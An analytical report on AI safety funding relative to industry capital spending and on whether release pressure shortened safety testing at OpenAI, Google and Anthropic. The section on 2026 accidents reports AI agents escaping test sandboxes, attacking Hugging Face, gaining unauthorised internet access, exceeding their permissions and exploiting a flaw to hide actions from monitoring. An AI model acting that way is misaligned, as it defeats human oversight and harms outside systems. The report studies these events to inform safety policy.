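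That joint fund also pays other testers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its latest grantees include SecureBio, which is assessing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois, which is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. The average grant was just over $450,000, which is enough to fund a small team but not an organisation the size of METR. Apollo has received money from this fund and from the foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers.

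The joint fund reduces the conflict of interest that comes with industry money, because a grantee doesn't depend on the one developer whose model it is testing. Some conflict remains because developers still provide much of the money.

Outside tests matter because, as Stanford HAI notes, they don't always confirm what developers report. Outsiders can also investigate accidents. After agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake.

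The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another under independent supervision, with a focus on security before a model's release. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. No one can win the prize unless developers agree to take part, so it may go unclaimed for some time.

Coefficient's plans are larger. In September 2026 it invited founders to propose new AI safety organisations through a programme called Project Tailwind. Funding starts at $200,000 for the earliest projects and rises to $200 million or more for organisations ready to expand, according to Manifund. One $200 million award would exceed what the 11 American organisations expected to spend in 2025. Coefficient hasn't said how many awards of that size it will make, and it may make none.

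### Choosing a total for AI spending

The main measures of total AI spending are what developers spend, what investors put into AI companies, and what large technology companies spend on data centres and chips. Adding them together would count some dollars three times. For example, an investor might put money into OpenAI, which uses it to rent computers from Microsoft, which uses the rent to buy chips.

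Developers' costs are the closest measure of what critics usually mean, the money spent on building more powerful models. But these costs also include running existing models for customers. A company whose chatbot becomes more popular will spend more on chips even if its research budget stays the same, and safety's share of its costs will fall. Comparable figures are also scarce. Alphabet's accounts, for example, mix Google's spending on AI with the costs of its search engine and YouTube.

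Private investment measures money that companies raise, not money they spend. A developer might raise $10 billion in December and spend it over the next three years. Investment totals also include start-ups that build products on other companies' models and have little influence over how powerful AI becomes. They leave out what Alphabet and Meta spend from their own profits, even though these companies are among the biggest spenders. Because private investment more than doubled in 2025, the US centre's unchanged $10 million fell by more than half as a share of it.

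Capex is easier to follow because the largest technology companies report it every quarter. But it includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud storage, and leaves out researchers' salaries, electricity and most rented computing. A count of four American companies also misses Chinese developers and specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which had 1.5 gigawatts of power in use by mid-2026 and contracts for 4.2 gigawatts.

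Capex also counts the full price of equipment in the year a company buys it. If a company buys $50 billion of chips and uses them for five years, its capex is $50 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards, although the chips cost it about $10 billion a year. Capex therefore overstates the yearly cost of AI during a boom and understates it afterwards. Most safety spending goes on salaries, which organisations pay every year.

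Governments are also large buyers of AI. According to Benaich, a selection of national AI programmes had pledged about $138 billion by October 2026 for computing power, infrastructure and domestic development, though some were still choosing suppliers. Nvidia reported more than $30 billion in revenue from such programmes in its 2026 financial year, a firmer figure than the pledges because it records sales. That revenue is about 300 times what Britain and the United States together gave their AI testing bodies in 2025.

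The four companies' capital expenditure is the best available measure for comparing one year with the next. It was about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

Estimates for 2026 have risen during the year. In February, analysts expected AI capex in the United States to exceed $600 billion (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). That figure covers a whole country but only AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. After the first-quarter results, the four companies' plans came to about $725 billion. By October, Benaich put the plans of four large American cloud companies at roughly $733 billion. These are presumably the same four, though his summary doesn't name them.

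Spending could still fall short of these plans. In the second quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 American data-centre projects worth nearly $68 billion in total. Most such projects take several years to build, so the effect on 2026 capex is probably much smaller than that.

### Shares in 2025 and 2026

On these figures, capex grows by 79% in 2026. The table converts British budgets at $1.33 to the pound and compares government financial years with calendar years, so the government rows are slightly less exact.

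| Source of safety funding | 2025 | Share of $410bn | 2026 | Share of $733bn | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 donors, if all plans hold | $566m | 0.138% | $1,852m | 0.253% | +83% |
| 13 donors, cautious estimate | $566m | 0.138% | $833m | 0.114% | −18% |
| UK AISI, original plan | $88m | 0.021% | $80m | 0.011% | −49% |
| UK AISI, with the new £120m spread over four years | $88m | 0.021% | $120m | 0.016% | −24% |
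| US centre, appropriation only | $10m | 0.0024% | $10m | 0.0014% | −44% |
| US centre, with its loan | $10m | 0.0024% | $15m | 0.0020% | −16% |
| 11 US safety organisations | $133m | 0.032% | No figure | | |

The last row overlaps with the donor rows, because the 11 organisations get much of their money from donors.

By Benaich's measure, donors gave enough in 2025 to cover about 12 hours of the four companies' capital spending. The amount they plan to give in 2026 would cover about 22 hours.

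Donors need to give more than about $1.01 billion in 2026 to raise their share above its 2025 level, so the result depends on how much of the planned money they actually give. The cautious estimate, which leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and halves nearly every other plan, is below that amount. If their giving tripled, it would be well above it.

The evidence so far suggests that safety's share of AI spending is steady or rising. The known grants and near-term plans of Coefficient, SFF, Astralis, Lightcone Commons, the OpenAI Foundation, BlueDot and Manifund total roughly $840 million, with some overlap and some money that a strict definition would exclude. This total omits Longview, Macroscopic, several smaller donors and most grants from the last two months of the year. Together, these would need to add about $170 million for the share to hold steady, which seems achievable.

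The two government bodies are in a weaker position. UK AISI would need about £118 million in 2026/27, nearly twice its original budget for that year, to equal the same share of the four companies' capex as in 2025. The money announced in October won't cover the difference unless the institute receives about half of it immediately. Even £100 million a year from 2027/28 would be a smaller share than in 2025 unless the companies cut their capex below $621 billion.

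H.R. 9363, one of the two main proposals in Washington, would give the US centre $20 million a year. That would restore the centre's funding to its 2025 level relative to capex only while capex stayed below $820 billion, 12% more than the companies plan to spend in 2026. The other proposal, the White House's request for $28 million, would be enough until capex reached about $1.15 trillion. The centre's funding relative to capex could therefore fall below the 2025 level within a year or two even if Congress doubled its appropriation.

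The table's largest omission is AI companies' own safety spending. If frontier developers spent $48.5 billion in 2025, the amount at which Benaich's claim becomes true, each 1% they put into safety would be $485 million, nearly as much as all 13 donors gave. Outsiders can't calculate safety's overall share of AI spending without knowing the actual percentage. The table is more reliable for showing how well particular funders have kept pace with AI spending.

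Comparing safety funding with revenue instead of capex can also reverse the trend. Donor money in 2025 equalled about 1.9% of OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026. Donors' plans for 2026 equal about 1.8% of the two companies' annualised revenue in late summer, so the share would fall slightly even if donors carried out every plan. It would rise against capex, which is growing by 79% in a year, whereas the companies' revenue grew three and a half times in a few months. The revenue comparison is rough because it sets a full year's giving against revenue at one point in time. Still, people can choose whichever measure supports their view of whether safety is falling behind.

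### Stuart Russell's 10,000 to 1

A starker comparison, attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that spending on more powerful AI exceeds spending on AI safety by 10,000 to 1. Russell has studied AI for over 40 years, wrote one of its main textbooks and founded a research centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. People take the figure seriously because of his expertise, but it means little without a year and a definition of each kind of spending.

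If the larger side is the four companies' capex, 10,000 to 1 implies that safety received $41 million in 2025. Donors alone gave almost 14 times as much. The ratio of capex to other kinds of safety funding varies enormously:

| Safety funding counted | Ratio in 2025 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 donors, if all plans hold | 720 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 11 US safety organisations | 3,100 to 1 | No figure |
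| UK AISI and the US centre together (original plans) | 4,200 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |
| US centre alone, without its loan | 41,000 to 1 | 73,000 to 1 |

Russell's figure is roughly right for 2026 if safety funding means only the regular budgets of the British and American testing bodies. It is far too high if safety funding means all the money that goes to AI safety. Counting the companies' own safety teams would lower the true ratio further, as would using a smaller total for AI spending. For example, the 2025 ratio for donors would be about 86 to 1 if AI spending meant only developers' costs of $48.5 billion.

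Bove reports that at the India summit in February 2026, Russell based his case for stronger government action on companies' incentives, an argument that doesn't depend on how safety spending compares with total AI spending. Russell said he believed that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them. If he is right, a company could employ a large, well-paid safety team and still release a model before the team had finished testing it.

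## Did pressure to release products weaken safety testing?

Commercial pressure shortened safety testing at OpenAI at least once. A member of its testing team admitted that the company squeezed its GPT-4o tests into one week before a fixed launch date in 2024, and testers described similar haste in 2025. Evidence about other companies is weaker because it mostly concerns late reports and changed promises, which can occur even when testing is thorough. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed some work for safety reasons, though OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did so after their models had gained access to real systems.

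### How a launch date squeezes testing

Safety testers usually work near the end of a project because they need a model that is almost finished. If the company has already set a launch date, they get whatever time is left:

testing time = launch date − date the model is ready

Suppose a company plans to finish a model eight weeks before launch, but development overruns by six weeks and the launch date stays fixed. That delay may be modest for a year-long project, yet it cuts testing from eight weeks to two without changing the testing budget. Testers could start earlier on an unfinished version, but it would differ from the model the public will use.

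The company could also postpone the launch. Suppose *p* is the chance that an extra week of testing reveals a serious fault that the company then fixes, *H* is the harm the fault would have caused, and *s* is the share of that harm that the company itself would bear. If a week's delay costs *C*, a company that cares only about profit will keep testing while

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

With invented values of 1%, $2 billion and 20%, the extra week of testing is worth $4 million to the company and $20 million to society as a whole. The company will wait if the delay costs it $3 million. If a rival releases a similar model and customers start to switch, the cost of waiting might rise to $10 million. The company will then launch, even though the model is just as dangerous and the extra week would still be worth more to society than it costs the company.

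### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new "preparedness" procedures, which test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush these tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. According to the Post's report, carried by the Sun Journal, the company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun.

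OpenAI disputed the criticism but did not dispute the timetable. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the tests took one week. He called that sufficient but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

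The representative's account is the best evidence because he had strong reason to defend the company and still confirmed the main facts. He also gave reasons to think the team used the week better than it might seem. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities. In April its leaders had agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which model OpenAI released, though the plan seems designed to protect the launch date. The internal group that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders also had limited time.

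Booking the evaluators cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The testers seem to have lacked time more than money, and a bigger budget would not have helped them much once the launch date was set.

GPT-4o may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he was presumably describing earlier work. People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be critical, but his complaint fits what the three insiders said about GPT-4o. None of them claimed that the tests had missed a catastrophic ability, and the staff had expected the model to pass.

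### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, after allowing several months in the past. The article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), relies on eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said the tests had become less thorough and blamed competition from Meta, Google, xAI and others. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeat the main claims from the same article, so they don't add independent support.

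| Model | Release or report | Reported testing time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | Six months | Mainly outside experts trying to break the model |
| GPT-4o | Released May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's preparedness tests |
| o3 | Reported April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Safety checks by people involved in testing |

The table exaggerates the trend because its rows measure different things. A week of preparedness tests by a rehearsed team is not directly comparable with six months of open-ended work by outsiders. The testing period for GPT-4, the baseline, may also have been unusually long. Still, after GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time for testing, and less than a year later some testers had as little as before.

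The long test of GPT-4 produced useful results. One tester told the Financial Times (2023) that he had used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and OpenAI changed the model before releasing it more widely. Another tester said in 2025 that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A test lasting less than a week would miss such abilities unless better methods found them much faster.

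OpenAI accepted that its safety testing had become shorter but denied that this had made it worse. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation is a good explanation for some of the change. A computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, and an experienced team can reuse last year's tests. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people find by experimenting and following up odd results. The *Financial Times* also reported two practices that speed alone can't excuse:

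- OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, for example by training them on specialised virology data to see how much they could help someone misuse biology. It had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. Such tests need outside experts, special data, engineers and computing power, so cost as well as time may have discouraged them. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of test and that its approach was the best available.
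- Some tests used "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model that the company went on to improve before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models.

Testing an early checkpoint is a reasonable way to gain time, and OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But later training could add an ability the testers never saw. A short repeat test of the final version would reduce that risk, but it would have to happen in the busiest days before a launch.

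### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" in late March 2025 without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

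The documents appeared in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | Public preview released without a model card |
| 2 April | Google says the model had pre-release testing and a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| Late June | A longer report appears |
| 29 August | Sixty British lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its commitments |

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called the first model card "meager" and "worrisome". In their letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, the lawmakers objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside tests. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. It said its models undergo "rigorous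 safety checks", including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Much of the disagreement is about when a model counts as released. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The lawmakers wanted the deadline to apply from the day the public could use a model. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because someone can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Google's approach lets a company gain users and publicity for months before it has to explain its tests fully.

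Google could have finished its tests in March and taken three weeks to write them up, so the late report doesn't mean the testing was late. In April the company didn't answer questions about whether the British or American government had tested the model. By August it had said that UK AISI had done so, but gave no dates. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much government testing took place before the preview or whether it affected the release.

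Other companies' safety reports that spring were also late, short or missing. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launch. It decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That decision is easier to defend than a late report on a company's best model, since OpenAI already had more capable systems on the market. Critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 too short.

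Several companies fell short at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed growing pressure to be first. But the new American administration had made clear that it wanted lighter regulation, so companies had less to fear from breaking a voluntary promise. Publication dates can't show which explanation is right.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

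Written policies are easier to check than testing times, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025. This narrowed what the framework covers, but doesn't by itself mean that tests were rushed.

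Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general commitment to pause. The policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It originally required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place once a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause development and release if it couldn't provide them.

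Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model currently counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
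- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

The policy contains no commitment to delay in a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest.

Anthropic attributes its policy to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do useful safety research. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. So competition influenced the policy, by Anthropic's own account. But the company also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it was preparing for future pressure rather than explaining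 a past decision not to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Some of the strongest security measures may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. The company also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. Anthropic looked for further evidence, partly by supporting a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Testing can therefore fall behind new models even if nobody cuts a test short.

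Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, were critical at first but became more positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The old promise also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a costly pause.

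The main argument against the change is that a pause would have been a powerful warning. A developer that stops work despite serious harm to its business is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund fear that some will copy the weaker promise without the new reports that came with it. Their more favourable conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused anyway, but the change loses more if there was a real chance that it would have.

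Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy didn't lower any existing safeguards. It requires a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, a review by outsiders, who have 30 days to comment. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

Fewer tests can sometimes be better. In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The same revision removed a specific requirement to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but dropping the compute requirement removed a minimum that outsiders could have used to judge the company's effort. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July,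 still contains the appendix on competitors.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached real computer systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

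Lack of money is an unlikely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of more than $100 billion by late summer. Basic mistakes contributed to each incident, and even a wealthy, careful team could make any of them once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, another company had left internet access open in Anthropic's case, and OpenAI had a faulty configuration in September.

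Haste may still explain why the companies didn't catch the errors in time. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). So it had been training capable agents before those protections were ready. The company may have been in a hurry or underestimated what its models would do.

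The September accident is harder to excuse because OpenAI had a serious warning in July. METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes by 22 October. These problems suggest that OpenAI's protections had not kept up with its agents, but they don't show whether managers had refused to give staff more time.

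All these accidents happened during the companies' own development and testing, so they don't by themselves show that the companies tested too little. A company that ran fewer tests with dangerous agents would probably have had fewer such accidents, but would also have known less about its models. The number of known accidents also depends on how hard companies look for them. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and a company that didn't could find fewer accidents without being safer.

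One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was newly available to the public. Its pre-release tests may have missed the behaviour seen in the attack, or the behaviour may have appeared only in the unusual conditions of the internal test, where hundreds of agents worked together. AI safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development.

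### Pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI did then pause some work, and it was not the only company to do so:

| Company | What it paused or delayed in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Some training environments and outside cybersecurity tests, disclosed on 31 August | Unauthorised access during tests |
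| Meta | Release of a Muse model, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | The September escape |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests |

The August pause at OpenAI applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which models earn rewards on practice tasks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The second pause was also short. OpenAI dated the escape to 20 September, so at most 11 days passed before training resumed. During that time, the company blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting.

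Anthropic's pauses show that a company can stop work without having promised to, since it had dropped its general commitment only months earlier. But a pause does not always increase testing. Anthropic said in its August post that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. This was sensible while the test environments were unsafe, but it meant that outsiders tested its models less for a time.

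During these pauses, expensive chips and researchers were not doing their usual work and competitors could catch up, so the pauses are evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety. However, most followed an accident. A popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them in posts quoted by Fortune (2026) but asked for the next one to come "proactively". Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter, but the accidents alone would have been reason enough to pause.

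OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped a planned launch after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions during testing. This is how pre-deployment testing should work, though the decision was probably easier because OpenAI had started releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, a few weeks earlier and already had a leading product to sell.

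Less is known about Meta's delay. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had an interest in showing that companies can be trusted to delay risky models on their own. Even so, delaying a product is more persuasive than making a general statement about caution.

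### What would show that pressure caused worse testing?

There is good evidence that a launch date shortened the safety tests for GPT-4o. It is much less clear that the shorter tests were worse, or that longer ones would have changed the release. For o3, it is uncertain whether release pressure shortened testing, because competition and automation could both have reduced the time.

Company records could help show whether commercial pressure or automation shortened testing. For each model, researchers would need the original testing schedule, the actual schedule, the reason for any change and the date of the nearest competing launch. Commercial pressure would be the likely cause if testing times shrank mainly when a rival was about to release something, but automation would be a better explanation if they shrank by similar amounts at other times too. Researchers would also need to account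 for how much was new in each model, because a small update needs less testing than a model with new abilities. An answer to the British lawmakers' request for exact testing timelines would provide part of this information.

Refused requests for more testing time would be especially useful evidence. If managers denied testers another month because of a rival's launch, the cause would be fairly clear. Without such a request, managers may have had no reason to think the tests were inadequate, though testers may also have kept quiet because they expected a refusal.

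Independent testers could check whether shorter tests are worse by studying models after release. They might retest ten models that had a week of testing and ten that had two months, spending another two months on each with the same access as the original testers. If they found serious faults in six of the first group and one of the second, that would suggest that short tests miss important problems, provided the models were otherwise similar. If they found serious faults in two models from each group, OpenAI's claim that its faster methods work just as well would look much stronger.

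## Does a small share of spending mean safety is underfunded?

A small share of AI spending doesn't by itself show that safety is underfunded, because the right budget depends on what the next dollar would achieve. One reason to think more money would help is that the possible losses are enormous, and another is that grant-makers turn down some projects they consider good. But the largest donor now finds people scarcer than money, and testers can't buy access to a model if its developer refuses to share it.

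### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for a fixed share. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, and its 25 authors include Stuart Russell.

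"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that safety problems won't disappear as models improve. A more capable model may be better at exploiting weak supervision, for example by giving false answers that look convincing. When the paper was published, researchers had done little work on many of these problems, and only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The paper argues that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early, and that without better methods, a careful developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and falling behind less careful rivals.

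These arguments support spending more on safety, but they don't show that the share should be one third. The paper describes that share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, so the figure seems to rest on the idea that the two should be roughly equal. The one-third figure also covers work that a strict count of AI safety funding would exclude, such as reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled cyber-attacks.

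The proposal applies to research budgets, which can be much smaller than capex. If a company spends $100 billion on capex and $15 billion on AI research, a third of its research budget is $5 billion, or 5% of its capex. Donors' giving in 2025 equalled 0.14% of capex, not of research budgets, so comparing it with one third doesn't show that safety funding should rise 240-fold.

### Shares of computing power

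Other proposals set aside computing power instead of money. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government require frontier developers to use at least 5% of their compute for safety research, rising later to perhaps 25%. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Under the 25% requirement, at least 70% of compute would go to serving customers, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

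A regulator would struggle to enforce such a rule, because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows more about its research than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. This is one reason to start at 5%, since little harm would follow even if companies misused all of it.

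In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan models what extra safety compute might achieve. He starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use to make room for extra safety work, most of which happens early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario built on other people's risk judgements, so they can't establish the right share. His finding about timing is more useful. Because early safety research protects against everything that comes later, a developer in his main scenario should devote relatively more compute to it at the start than a constant share would allow.

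The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Aviation regulators also base their requirements on risk. As the AI Futures Project notes, the American regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A manufacturer has to meet that standard whether safety takes up 5% or 50% of its costs. Nobody can yet measure AI risk nearly as precisely, which makes safety's share of spending an attractive measure despite its faults.

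### Working back from the possible losses

Some economists judge safety spending by what avoiding a catastrophe would be worth, not by the size of the AI industry's budget. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000.

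How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. If *s* is the best share of GDP to spend, Jones finds that

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years of average consumption for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so a country should spend a little under 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

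The recommended budget is much higher in his fuller model, at 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. This assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the average recommended budget was 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, over 500 times what Manifund's 13 donors gave in 2025.

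The fuller model's results look too high for its own assumptions. Under those assumptions, spending a year's GDP ($85,000 per person) would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, which would make spending look about ten times more worthwhile than it is.

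A higher risk would change the answer. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same spending would be worth $125,000 per person, more than it costs.

Smaller budgets can be worthwhile even if they reduce risk only slightly. There are about 340 million Americans, so if each life is valued at $10 million, an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 3.4 million. Many safety projects might achieve this, but there is no reliable way to measure whether they do.

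Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society spends far too little. Even using the lowest risk estimates from AI experts, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe. However, this figure assumes that the spending guarantees a good outcome, and no funder can currently buy that guarantee.

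### What the next dollar achieves

Most AI spending pays for chips and buildings, while safety spending mostly pays for staff, so there is no obvious reason for the two to grow at the same rate. If a company builds a second data centre to offer an existing model to more customers, its capital spending may double, but testers don't have to discover the model's abilities again. The company would need more monitoring, because more customers mean more chances for misuse, but not necessarily twice as much alignment research.

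An invented example shows how the right share can change. A testing body can expand in steps of $10 million, and finding a serious fault before release is worth $2 million to society. The easiest faults to find come first:

| Step | Extra faults found | Value | Extra faults found if models have twice as many | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $10m | 20 | $40m | 40 | $80m |
| Second $10m | 12 | $24m | 24 | $48m |
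| Third $10m | 3 | $6m | 6 | $12m |
| Fourth $10m | 1 | $2m | 2 | $4m |

At first, the testing body should have $20 million, because the third step costs more than it is worth. If total AI spending is $100 billion, that is 0.02% of the total. If AI spending then doubles without making models riskier, the right budget is still $20 million, which is now 0.01% of the total. If spending doubles and the models also have twice as many faults, the third step becomes worthwhile and the budget should rise to $30 million. That is 0.015% of the total, still less than the original 0.02%.

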